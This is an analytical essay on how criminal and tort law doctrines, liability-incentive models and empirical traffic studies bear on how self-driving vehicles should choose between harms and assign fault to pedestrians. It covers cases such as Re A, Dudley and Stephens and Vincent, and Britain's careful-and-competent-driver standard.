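Principle 1 rests on the necessity defence. Florida's standard jury instructions allow it if the defendant reasonably believed there was an emergency she had not intentionally caused, the emergency threatened significant and imminent harm, she had no other reasonable way to avoid that harm, and the harm she avoided outweighs the harm she caused. On the arithmetic alone, swerving in the running example would meet this test, since 0.6 outweighs 0.4. D'Amato and colleagues reach a different result because they ask whether the manoeuvre breaches a duty to someone else instead of weighing the harms.

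They also separate what a vehicle should do from what its maker can later plead. If the vehicle caused the emergency, its maker might lose the defence. The vehicle should still break a traffic rule to avoid injuring someone, because being at fault doesn't make the injury any less bad.

Courts have been much more cautious about necessity when the lesser harm is a death. In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, Santoni de Sio (2017) reconstructs the courts' reasons and applies them to self-driving vehicles. He first distinguishes an excuse from a justification. An excuse clears the person but leaves the act wrong, as when a bank clerk hands over the bank's money at gunpoint. A justification makes the act itself lawful, as in self-defence.

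Some courts have treated necessity as an excuse for people whose will gives way under extreme pressure. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, escaping passengers forced a man off a rope ladder that he was blocking. This excuse could never cover a vehicle's programming, because developers write the software months before a crash, without that pressure. But judges have also accepted necessity for decisions made calmly.

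The clearest example is *Re A* (2001), in which the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins. The stronger twin was keeping the weaker one alive. Doctors gave the stronger twin a 94 per cent chance of surviving the operation, which was certain to kill her sister. Without the operation, they expected both twins to die within six months. One judge relied explicitly on necessity. A programmed choice to endanger someone could therefore be justified in principle, though how far the justification extends is still a question.

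### Killing one person to save others

English courts had previously taken a stricter view. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), four shipwrecked sailors were starving in a small boat. On the twentieth day, two of them killed a third, who seemed close to death, so that the others could eat him. A passing ship later rescued the survivors. The court convicted both men of murder, but the Queen reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.

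*Re A* relaxed this rule only slightly. Santoni de Sio identifies three features that set the case apart: the weaker twin was, through no fault of her own, preventing her sister's survival, she would have died soon in any case, and a court had authorised the operation after hearing experts. None of these applies to the person on the kerb, who is not preventing anyone's survival and would otherwise be unhurt, and whom no court has authorised anyone to harm.

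Lawyers could instead apply a simple lesser-evil test, which permits killing one person to prevent more deaths. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, justifies conduct that avoids a greater harm than the one the law was trying to prevent, and according to its official commentary, this defense was not meant to exclude intentional killing. Most courts have refused to extend the defense to such killings, as *Crashing into the Unknown* (Gurney, 2016) also reports.

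Santoni de Sio gives several reasons for this reluctance. People have no agreed scale for comparing the value of different lives, and in an emergency they would have no time to use one. A computer could be fast enough to apply a scale, but its speed would not settle what the scale should be. A policy can also have effects beyond the crash, since people might feel less safe walking on the pavement if they knew that vehicles would sometimes mount it to reduce deaths.

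He takes another argument from the legal scholar George Christie. Because a justified act is lawful, bystanders may help with it and nobody may forcibly resist it. If swerving were justified, a friend of the person on the kerb would have no right to hold the vehicle in its lane, even if able to. Christie considers this absurd, but *Re A* had the same implication, since the twins' parents could not stop the surgeons.

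The argument from precedent has a different weakness. Dudley and Stephens needed their victim's body, so his death was the means by which they survived. The vehicle saves the two pedestrians by leaving the lane, and would save them even if nobody were on the kerb. It also imposes a 0.4 chance of death rather than certain death. These differences make *Dudley* weak authority against swerving, but they do not provide authority for it. Santoni de Sio thinks that a programmer who foresaw a death without aiming at it might escape a charge of intentional murder, but probably not one of manslaughter.

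His conclusions for designers mostly agree with those of D'Amato and colleagues. He considers it unacceptable to program vehicles to systematically hit people who would not otherwise have been involved. He rejects steering at people because they were careless, since a victim's negligence is rarely a defence in criminal law. He also holds that a carmaker may not protect its passengers at the expense of people outside the vehicle, even though it has a contract with its customers and none with pedestrians.

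Santoni de Sio disagrees with them about property. In *Ruiz v. Forman* (1974), a court cleared a lorry driver who had damaged someone's property to avoid colliding with another vehicle. Santoni de Sio infers that designers may, and perhaps must, program a vehicle to damage property to protect people. That seems plainly better than a ban that treats hitting an empty parked car like hitting a person.

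He also argues that a vehicle may not steer at a pedestrian or cyclist, even a careless one, if it could hit another vehicle instead, because drivers accept responsibility for using dangerous machines. In the scenario with an occupied opposite lane, this rule would apparently require the vehicle to swerve into an oncoming car. But the people in that car would not have been involved without the swerve, so his ban on hitting uninvolved people seems to forbid this. He does not explain which rule should prevail.

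### Gurney's case for minimising harm

Gurney would let the vehicle swerve. He proposes that it minimise expected harm within a few fixed limits, such as a ban on choosing victims by race, sex or religion. He also considers a rule that puts people before property but shows that it fails when applied to small risks. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 90 per cent chance of causing $400,000 of property damage and the other has a 0.00001 per cent chance of severely injuring someone. Following the rule means accepting an expected loss of $360,000 to remove a one-in-ten-million risk, which amounts to $3.6 trillion for each severe injury prevented.

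Existing law discourages manufacturers from redirecting harm. In one of Gurney's cases, a human driver is about to hit five people, and the vehicle's software could take over and steer into one person instead. American common law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, so the manufacturer probably isn't liable if the software does nothing, but it may be liable for the death if the software intervenes. Even if the vehicle could save all five by hitting a parked car, the manufacturer might have to pay for the car. Gurney adds that a court might find a vehicle defective for failing to intervene when it could have saved everyone, which would weaken the incentive to do nothing.

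He accepts that *Dudley* rules out a necessity defence for the death of the one person, but he considers a prosecution impractical. No employee would have known who the victim would be or when the crash would happen. For similar reasons, he does not think a victim could sue for battery. A baseball player knows he will hit some balls into the crowd during a season, but that does not make him liable for intentionally striking a spectator.

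This comparison understates how specific the programming can be. The player is trying to hit the ball onto the field, whereas the software in the running example would detect a person on the kerb and steer towards that person as the less harmful option. The programmer has decided what will happen to whoever is standing there, without knowing who it will be.

Gurney would give manufacturers complete immunity from criminal prosecution over these choices, and immunity from civil claims if their technology had not caused the emergency and the vehicle's choice was not egregious. In the running example, the vehicle would swerve and its manufacturer would owe the person on the kerb nothing. The victim or their family could still sue the two pedestrians who caused the danger, but pedestrians seldom have the kind of insurance that drivers do.

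### Paying for a justified choice

The law can permit a choice without granting immunity for it. The Supreme Court of Minnesota's decision in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910) shows that an entirely reasonable act can still create a duty to pay for its consequences.

On 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By the time the crew had finished, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing each rope as it broke or wore through. Wind and waves threw the ship against the dock all night and did $500 of damage.

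The court found no negligence, agreeing that casting off would have been highly imprudent and that the crew had shown good seamanship. The ship's owner still had to pay, because the crew had deliberately held the ship in place, which preserved the ship but damaged the dock. If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, or if the ropes had broken without anyone's negligence, the owner would have owed nothing. The court compared the crew to a starving man who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can.

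Two judges dissented. They thought the damage was an inevitable accident and that a dock owner who contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. They also argued that replacing a worn rope should not create a liability that would not have existed if the first rope had held.

The majority also discussed *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case in which a dock owner's employee untied a boat that had taken shelter from a storm without permission. The storm drove the boat ashore, and the dock owner had to pay for the resulting injuries. Together, the cases mean that a dock owner may not turn away a ship in danger but can recover the cost of the damage it does.

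For a vehicle designer, *Vincent* separates whether an action was right from whether the victim is owed compensation, two questions that lawyers often answer together. A court could decide that swerving was the right choice and still award full damages to the person on the kerb, without finding the swerve negligent. The award would not show that the vehicle should have stayed in lane.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. *Vincent* concerned a damaged dock, and a rule that lets people use someone else's property in an emergency does not let them use someone else's body. The shipowner was also paying for a benefit to itself, since the crew had saved its ship, whereas in the running example the swerve benefits the pedestrians, not the vehicle's owner. *Vincent* would fit better if the vehicle had hit a bystander to save its own passenger.

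Making the vehicle's owner pay could also make swerving more expensive for the owner than staying in lane. Suppose a death costs $1 million and the vehicle was not negligent before the emergency. If staying in lane is lawful, the owner owes the pedestrians nothing, but if *Vincent* applies to the swerve, the owner can expect to pay $400,000. Christie argued that people who damage property to save lives should not have to compensate its owner, because the fear of paying might stop them from acting. His rule would leave an innocent person with the loss. A compulsory insurance fund for all self-driving vehicles could pay the victim without making the swerve more expensive for any one owner.

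### Sudden emergencies

A human driver who swerved onto the kerb by reflex might not need a justification. Under the sudden-emergency doctrine, a driver who faces an unexpected danger with no time to think is not negligent merely because a wiser choice was available. American courts have applied the doctrine to drivers who encountered a deer in the road or an oncoming car in their lane.

Gurney describes two limits on the doctrine. Drivers can't rely on it if their own negligence created the emergency, so a manufacturer that supplied faulty brakes could not use it. Some states have also restricted or abolished the doctrine.

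Whether a programmed choice qualifies depends on why courts make the allowance. Gurney suggests a manufacturer could invoke the doctrine if its vehicle made a poor decision while avoiding a danger somebody else had caused. He also quotes Patrick Lin, who argues that programmers and manufacturers "do not operate under the sanctuary of reasonable instincts". They decide without urgent time pressure and should therefore decide better than a startled driver.

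Lin's argument is convincing for foreseeable types of emergency. A pedestrian stepping into the road is one of the most common dangers a vehicle faces, and engineers can spend years deciding how it should respond. A manufacturer has a better case for leniency if no reasonable design team would have anticipated the emergency, or if the sensors had only a fraction of a second to identify an object. Even then, the court should ask whether the team took reasonable care to prepare the vehicle for surprises, not whether the software was under stress.

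The doctrine also helps explain why courts offer so little guidance about swerving. If a startled driver could reasonably have gone either way, a court can find her not negligent without deciding which way was right. A manufacturer, however, has to decide which way the car should go.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which received royal assent on 20 May 2024, requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The transport secretary must consider the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

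The phrase comes from the existing legal test for human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. It sets a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The department published a draft of the principles in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that ran until 9 September. The lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as self-driving at that time under an earlier Act of 2018.

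The draft describes careful and competent driving through ten principles about behaviour and sets no numerical target for collisions. The government argued that early fleets would be too small to provide reliable statistics. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which requires such driving to be at least as safe as that of a competent and careful human.

Several of the principles apply to the running example, but they support different choices. Under the sixth, vehicles should minimise risk to occupants and other road users, and minimise the potential for harm when risks do arise. On its own, this favours swerving. But under the same principle, vehicles should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, and a policy of swerving would expose people on the kerb to a danger they would not face if vehicles stayed in lane. Other principles,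 that vehicles should follow traffic law and behave predictably, favour staying in lane.

D'Amato and colleagues rank their principles so that a planner can resolve such conflicts, but the British draft does not rank its own. Comparing the vehicle with a careful and competent driver does not resolve the conflicts either, because such a driver would usually have slowed down before the choice arose. Santoni de Sio argues that a public authority, preferably an elected one, should decide whether vehicles may ever deliberately steer at someone. The 2024 Act makes a minister responsible for the safety principles, but under the June draft a manufacturer would still have to decide whether its vehicles stay in lane or swerve.

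## How each rule affects other people's care

Other road users will get used to how manufacturers program their vehicles to steer, and may change their own behaviour in response. A rule that minimises harm in one incident could therefore increase total harm over many. For example, if vehicles always protect careless pedestrians, some careful ones may stop looking for traffic. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take less care when somebody else bears some of the consequences.

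### When the victim acts first

Shavell modelled accidents in which two parties act in turn and each chooses whether to take care. For example, a pedestrian steps into the road, and a driver then chooses whether to slow down. The table splits Shavell's total costs into the cost of care and the cost of injury, assuming that care costs each party 10.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected injury | Total |
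|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Only the driver | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Only the pedestrian | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the driver is strictly liable but has a contributory-negligence defence. If she sees that a pedestrian is careless, she has no reason to slow down, because she will owe him nothing. He would then bear an expected injury of 100. If he spends 10 on care, he gets full compensation for any injury, so he takes care. The driver then slows down too, because spending 10 to do so cuts her expected payment from 50 to 10. The total cost of care and expected injury is 30, the lowest possible.

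Without the defence, the pedestrian receives compensation whether or not he takes care, so he saves the 10. The driver still slows down, because 10 for care plus 30 in damages is less than 100. The total is 40, so the defence seems worth having.

However, some people overlook the risk altogether, and no rule about damages will make them careful. With the defence, drivers have no reason to slow down for them, and each such encounter costs 100. If 20 per cent of pedestrians are oblivious, the average cost with the defence is

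0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44

Without the defence, the figure is still 40. The two rules give the same figure when the oblivious share *s* satisfies 30(1 − *s*) + 100*s* = 40, so *s* is one in seven. Above that share, the defence does more harm than good.

Courts can do better than either rule by splitting the loss, as comparative negligence does. If a careless pedestrian recovers half his loss, carelessness costs him an expected 15, which is more than the 10 he would spend on care. A driver facing an oblivious pedestrian also slows down, because she expects to bear 25 if she does and 50 if she doesn't. With these numbers, both take care if a careless pedestrian's share of the loss is between one third and six sevenths.

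Ordinary negligence without the defence has the same result. A driver who slows down owes nothing, so the pedestrian bears any remaining injury. He loses 30 if he is careless and 20, including the cost of care, if he is careful. If the driver fails to slow down for a careless pedestrian, she is negligent and pays, like the wagon's owner in *Davies v. Mann*.

| Rule | Cost per attentive pedestrian | Cost per oblivious pedestrian | Average if 20% are oblivious |
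|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with the defence | 30 | 100 | 44 |
| Strict liability without the defence | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Strict liability, careless pedestrians recover half | 30 | 40 | 32 |
| Ordinary negligence without the defence | 30 | 40 | 32 |

Friedman is right that last clear chance weakens pedestrians' incentive to take care in this example, but the objection isn't decisive. Under ordinary negligence, carelessness costs the pedestrian 80 more than care if the defence applies and only 10 more if it doesn't. An extra cost of 10 is still enough to keep an attentive person careful.

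### A vehicle that always yields

A vehicle that brakes for everybody resembles the rule without the defence. It protects people who don't notice it but may encourage others to be careless. A vehicle that made no effort to avoid people who were in the wrong would resemble the rule with the defence. It would give attentive pedestrians a strong reason to wait, but it would run over people who stepped out without noticing it.

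The comparison is imperfect because braking doesn't compensate anyone. A pedestrian who steps in front of a yielding vehicle still faces some risk of injury, and if he judges that risk correctly, he takes care, as he would under ordinary negligence. If he believes the vehicle will always stop, he sees no reason to look.

The case for yielding therefore depends on how many attentive people become careless. In Shavell's example, each attentive person who becomes careless adds 10 to the total cost, while yielding to an oblivious person saves 60. If every attentive person becomes careless, yielding is worthwhile once about 14 per cent of pedestrians are oblivious. If only a quarter do, that threshold falls to 4 per cent.

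The example treats the driver's care as a fixed 10 per encounter, so it leaves out a drawback of yielding. On a busy street, pedestrians might push in front of the vehicle so often that it hardly moves. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### Evidence from roads and experiments

Some drivers openly take advantage of cautious vehicles. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver says she goes ahead of Waymo robotaxis even when they have the right of way, because she knows they will stop.

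Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this behaviour in about 26,000 short recordings of traffic around Waymo vehicles. Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo left a median gap of 7.58 metres, compared with 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. The difference remained among vehicles travelling at similar speeds. But fewer of the gaps ahead of Waymos were under 5 metres (9.1 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent ahead of human drivers).

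These drivers may be exploiting a vehicle that won't close the gap to keep them out. They may also have learned, correctly, that it brakes reliably, so a shorter gap may not be more dangerous. Alhuraish and colleagues think the speed of the cars cutting in is evidence of exploitation. Yet those cars were typically faster than the Waymo behind them, and a short gap is safer when the car in front is pulling away. Waymos also tend to leave more room in front, which may explain part of the difference.

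Three studies found that people follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. In another study, described in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025), drivers behaved differently only when they could see that a vehicle was automated. They therefore seem to have been acting on a belief about such vehicles.

How an automated vehicle drives also affects how people behave around it. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a driving simulator accelerated differently depending on whether an automated vehicle yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. In another simulator study, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant thought the automated cars were reckless, so they took more care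 around the cars and let them go first.

The evidence is mixed on whether pedestrians take less care around self-driving vehicles. *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes a survey of 493 people in Australia, who were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of a self-driving vehicle than a human-driven one and thought doing so was less dangerous. The survey measured only their stated intentions. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reviews one study in which pedestrians expected fully automated vehicles to always stop, and another that found no difference in how people behaved around them. In a third, most people who encountered a car with no visible driver stepped out without hesitating, but they were more cautious if it drove aggressively.

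Some roboticists would therefore make vehicles slightly threatening. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) models a crossing as a series of rounds in which the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to go fast or slow. In the model's solution, both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always a small chance that either will not. If one were certain to yield, the other could safely go first every time.

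Researchers tested the strategy on 27 volunteers, who each crossed 20 times in front of a small vehicle that moved at only 0.2 metres per second and could be stopped by a person on board. Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they approached, much as the model predicted. But they behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing about 3 seconds, when the realistic figure might be millions of seconds. Three volunteers forced emergency stops and later said they had been deliberately testing the person on board. They would not have been so aggressive without that safeguard.

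The volunteers' confidence in the emergency stop is a small example of moral hazard. But the experiment can't show whether the threat made people more careful, because Soni and Fox did not compare the threatening vehicle with one that always yielded. A manufacturer could also hardly defend deliberately building in a chance of hitting someone, since drivers owe a duty of care even to careless pedestrians. Soni and Fox suggest that vehicles could instead rely on a milder, more frequent penalty, such as coming uncomfortably close.

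Waymo has already made its cars less deferential. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the cars had begun rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, described them as impatient with pedestrians and willing to bend traffic laws. In an excerpt reproduced by Human Progress under the same title, Waymo's Chris Ludwick says the company wanted "confidently assertive" cars because passive ones disrupt traffic.

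*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's data show far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, but that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Neither finding shows whether assertive driving makes other people more careful.

### Liability when machines and people share the road

Pedestrians can sometimes reasonably take less care. *Automatorts* (Talley 2019) models a vehicle that avoids every accident in situations its designers anticipated but does nothing useful in any other. Pedestrians should take less care in the anticipated situations, because their care would only duplicate the vehicle's. In the others, they should usually be more careful than they would be around a human driver.

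On Shavell's numbers, such a vehicle must handle more than half of all situations to improve on two careful humans, even if designing it costs nothing. Two careful humans have a total cost of 30, while the cost is 60 when the vehicle fails and only the pedestrian takes care. This threshold assumes that pedestrians know when to be careful. If they can't tell and are careful everywhere, the vehicle must handle more than 60 per cent of situations. If they trust it everywhere, it must handle more than 70 per cent, because nobody takes care when it fails.

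Talley finds that strict liability without a victim-fault defence gives pedestrians no reason to take care and leads manufacturers to spend too much on design. With no liability, manufacturers spend nothing on it. Either a negligence standard for the vehicle's design or strict liability with a victim-fault defence can give both sides the right incentives, but courts may have to award more than the cost of the injury. The extra amount is the cost of the pedestrian's care divided by the chance of an accident. If care costs 2 dollars per encounter and leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury, a court would add 20,000 dollars. This makes the manufacturer pay for the care that its design requires of thousands of people who are never hurt and so can't sue.

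Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, add a lawmaker who decides how strict to be with human drivers relative to self-driving vehicles. A manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors will be, and human drivers choose how attentive to be around its vehicles. When a human driver and a self-driving vehicle collide, the human's share of the loss is

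s = (k / c_H) / (k / c_H + 1 / c_A)

where c_H is the human's level of care, c_A is the vehicle's, and k is the strictness of the human standard divided by that of the vehicle standard. If the vehicle takes twice as much care as the driver and k is 1, the driver bears two thirds of the loss. If k is 0.5, the driver bears half.

In simulations with k fixed at 1, the manufacturer bought better sensors as self-driving vehicles grew to about 70 per cent of traffic, and human drivers became less careful around them. These drivers were also less careful around the vehicles than around one another. Crashes and total costs still fell as the vehicles became more common, because the improvement in the vehicles outweighed the decline in human care.

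When Di and colleagues had the manufacturer of self-driving vehicles put much more weight on saving money on sensors, the vehicles became worse and human drivers became more attentive. The crash rate still rose until the vehicles made up about 40 per cent of traffic.

When the lawmaker could choose k, the best value fell below 1 once self-driving vehicles were the majority. The law was then stricter with the manufacturer, whose vehicles became more careful, and human drivers responded by taking even less care. In this part of the results, the best rule increases moral hazard, although Di and colleagues conclude that a well-designed liability rule helps prevent it. That increase is reasonable if machines can take care more easily than people can. The results depend on parameters the researchers chose, and the model has one manufacturer, no pedestrians, and drivers who always know what kind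 of vehicle they are meeting.

### Whether rare emergencies can deter anyone

A fault discount might discourage carelessness by exposing careless pedestrians to more danger, but it applies only when harm is unavoidable. In Shavell's model with the defence, by contrast, drivers stop taking care in every encounter with a careless pedestrian.

In the running example, a large enough discount raises expected deaths from 0.4 to 0.6. If such emergencies were the only accidents, the discount would have to prevent a third of them to offset the extra deaths. But deterring careless crossing would also prevent ordinary accidents, so the real threshold could be much lower. Suppose that for every 100 million times two people cross carelessly together, ten pedestrians die in ordinary accidents and one emergency like the running example occurs. The total is 10.4 deaths without the discount and 10.6 with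 it, so the discount would save lives if it prevented more than about 2 per cent of these crossings.

A fault discount seems unlikely to change how pedestrians behave. It would raise each pedestrian's chance of dying from 5 in 100 million to 5.3 in 100 million. Few people who accept the original risk would be put off by the increase, and most would never hear of it. A vehicle that sounds its horn or approaches assertively has a better chance of changing behaviour, because people experience it every time they cross. The case for a fault discount therefore has to rest on fairness.

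Vehicles would rarely have to choose whom to hit, which also weakens the worry that minimising expected harm would discourage motorcyclists from wearing helmets. Suppose that a rider has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an ordinary crash, in which a helmet lowers her chance of death from 0.5 to 0.29. Suppose also that a vehicle has to choose between her and another rider once in a million years of riding. Wearing a helmet lowers her annual chance of death in an ordinary crash by 210 in a million, and raises her chance of being killed by the vehicle's choice by at most 0.29 in a million. Steering at helmeted riders in these rare cases would give them almost no reason to stop wearing helmets. The effect could be larger if vehicles routinely passed helmeted riders more closely, because riders would face that danger on every journey.

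Frail pedestrians have few ways to protect themselves besides going out less. Calandrillo and Buehler object that the eggshell-skull rule weakens victims' reasons for self-protection, but someone with brittle bones has a strong reason to avoid a collision whatever a court would award. If vehicles reliably slowed down near people with walking frames, some of those people might go out more. This could count as reduced care in an accident model, although it would spare them a very burdensome precaution.

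### Adding injuries to the cost of care

Shavell's totals add the effort of looking both ways to the harm of being run over. When 20 per cent of pedestrians are oblivious, injuries make up 28 of the total of 44 under strict liability with the defence, and 30 of the total of 40 without it, so dropping the defence lowers the total but raises injuries. A lawmaker who wanted only to reduce injuries would therefore keep the defence until the oblivious share passed about 22 per cent. That lawmaker would also have to accept that the oblivious fifth of pedestrians suffer 20 of the 28 in injuries.

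The simulations by Di and colleagues show a similar trade-off. When self-driving vehicles were in the minority, the rule with the lowest total cost led to slightly more crashes than a rule holding humans and machines to the same standard.

The strict-liability calculation also assumes that damages fully compensate for an injury, which is why attentive pedestrians stop taking care when the defence is removed. If damages made up for less than half the harm, these pedestrians would stay careful without the defence. Money can't compensate someone for their own death, so for serious accidents the model probably exaggerates how much generous compensation encourages carelessness.

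In Shavell's model, attentive pedestrians also know exactly what risk they are taking. Real pedestrians have to infer it from how vehicles have behaved, and a manufacturer can change its vehicles' behaviour overnight. If a software update made Waymos less likely to wait for pedestrians, someone used to stepping out in front of them could be in danger, because the cars would look the same.

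## What a machine can know about fault and vulnerability in time

A court can spend months determining fault, hearing witnesses and reading medical records. A vehicle that used the same doctrines to decide whom to put at risk would have to determine fault before the crash, using its own sensors.

| Question | Where it matters | What a vehicle can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Who broke a rule? | Comparative negligence, fault discount | Positions, speeds and often the signal |
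| Why did they break it? | Excuses | Very little |
| What did they know? | Comparative negligence, last clear chance | At best, where someone is looking |
| How frail are they? | Eggshell-skull rule | A wheelchair or walking frame, but not brittle bones |
| Who can still act? | Last clear chance | Its own brakes, and a prediction about everyone else |
| Who is not yet in danger? | Duty of care | Positions and predicted paths |

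Sensors detect position and movement well, but motive, knowledge and health poorly. In the running example, the vehicle may detect that the signal is against the two pedestrians, but it can't detect that one of them is confused or that they are running from an attacker. Hidden frailty is less of a problem, because a designer can make a general allowance for it without the vehicle having to detect it in anyone. A general allowance can't replace a fault discount, because the discount's purpose is to treat particular people differently.

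### Substitutes for a finding of fault

Engineers usually replace these questions with easier ones, such as where other road users could lawfully go. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how software can work this out. The software computes all the space that another car could physically reach, then removes the parts the car could reach only by breaking a traffic rule, such as ignoring a no-passing sign. The automated vehicle plans a path that avoids the remaining space. The Munich planner's responsibility term relies on the same kind of set of lawfully reachable positions.

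Without some such assumption, a vehicle could hardly drive. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that if a vehicle assumed everyone in dense traffic would try to hit it, it would predict a collision every few seconds. But the assumption also limits the guarantee. The method in *SanDRA* (2025), which checks a language model's driving decisions against such sets, rules out collisions only if other road users follow the assumed traffic rules.

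*Formal Certification Methods* also mentions a bolder claim, that a vehicle bears no liability when its path would be safe if other road users obeyed the law. That can't be right as a general rule. In *Davies v. Mann*, the donkey should not have been on the highway, but the wagon's owner was still liable. The two pedestrians in the running example aren't obeying the law either, but they are the people the vehicle most needs to avoid.

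Driving benchmarks use a cruder test of fault. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents BehaviorBench, a set of simulated driving tests that assigns fault mainly from the geometry of a collision.

| Collision | Is the vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| The vehicle was standing still | No |
| It drove into a stationary road user | Yes |
| It closed in on a road user ahead | Yes |
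| Another vehicle hit it from behind | Only if it was changing lanes |
| The two touched side-on | Only if it was changing lanes |
| It touched a pedestrian or cyclist | Always |

An at-fault collision reduces the score for that scenario to zero. The rule for pedestrians and cyclists is useful because developers can't improve their scores by blaming the victim. But it is much stricter than negligence law, since it would blame a vehicle for hitting someone who jumped out from behind a van too late for anyone to brake. It also doesn't help in the running example, because staying in lane and swerving both score zero if the vehicle hits anyone, whether it hits one person or two.

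A third approach is to test whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, generate simulated collisions and put a model driver in the automated vehicle's place. They take the standard of a "careful and competent" driver from United Nations Regulation R157. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, they attribute it to the automated system.

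The researchers tried three versions of the model driver, which differ mainly in how quickly and how hard it brakes. The system was at fault in 88.7, 79.7 and 97.1 per cent of the collisions under the three versions respectively. It was at fault under all three in 73.8 per cent of collisions and under none in 2.2 per cent. In the remaining 24 per cent, the finding depended on which version they used.

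This is close to the question in *Loach*, where the court asked what the railway could have done with a proper brake. It is a sensible way to test a vehicle before allowing it on the road. But it assesses only the vehicle, and applying a fault discount requires knowing how careless the other person was.

### Computing foreseeability

*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software apply the Hand formula. Experts would first build a library of traffic scenarios and agree on how a reasonable automated vehicle behaves in each. The burden is the difference in expected cost between what the vehicle did and what a reasonable one would have done. If the burden is less than the probability of harm times the loss, the paper calls the accident foreseeable.

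In one example, a child follows a ball into the road, either on a quiet street where the vehicle is speeding or on a busy highway where it isn't. The loss figures come from American estimates of crash costs, including $1,869,000 for a death.

| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of what the vehicle did | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Expected cost of reasonable behaviour | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
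| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Probability times loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

The burden is so large on the highway because if a vehicle stopped abruptly, the car behind would run into it and might kill its passengers. Perry wanted courts to count this kind of harm to third parties.

However, "unforeseeable" is the wrong word for this result, even though a lawyer could accept the result itself. In the highway calculation, the vehicle puts the child's chance of dying at 45 per cent, so the danger is plainly foreseeable. The calculation shows that stopping would cause more harm than it prevented, which is a question of breach.

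The result also depends on when the calculation starts. For the quiet street, Kraus and colleagues calculate the probability of an accident three seconds before the crash. One second earlier, their vehicle predicts no accident. The expected loss falls to the $7,100 they assign to that outcome, which is below the burden of $28,000, so the same child counts as unforeseeable. They acknowledge that someone must define a "zone of potential" for each situation, late enough for the vehicle to predict the accident and early enough to prevent it. A company with poor sensors would benefit from a late start, much like the defendants with bad brakes in James's survey.

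### Language models as judges of negligence

Formulas leave out much of the judgement that jurors bring to a case, and language models can imitate some of it. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated with seven models an experiment that the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger had run on people. Participants read stories in which someone did not take a precaution and an accident followed, then rated that person's negligence on a 21-point scale. The stories differed in how expensive the precaution was and in whether 90 or 10 per cent of people normally took it.

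People rated the omission about 5 points more negligent when the precaution was common than when it was rare. They rated it 1.1 points more negligent when the precaution was cheap than when it was expensive, a difference that could have been chance. The models' ratings differed by 9.7 points for custom and 4.4 points for cost. Custom therefore had a larger effect than cost on both people's and models' ratings, but both effects were larger in the models.

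That fits poorly with the Hand formula, which depends on cost. Hand himself wrote in another case that some precautions are so important that people must take them even if nobody else does. A vehicle that relied on the models' judgement might treat jaywalkers more leniently in a city where jaywalking is common than in one where it is rare, even though the danger is the same.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 legal questions about quantities, such as how much notice a landlord should give. About half of the people estimated a reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest estimated an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they were more uniform than people's and tended to favour companies and the government. The median person said a car manufacturer should reasonably spend 15 per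 cent of its profits on additional safety features, while the median model answer was 5 per cent.

If a manufacturer put one model in every vehicle, the whole fleet would make the same mistakes, whereas jurors who disagree with each other make different ones.

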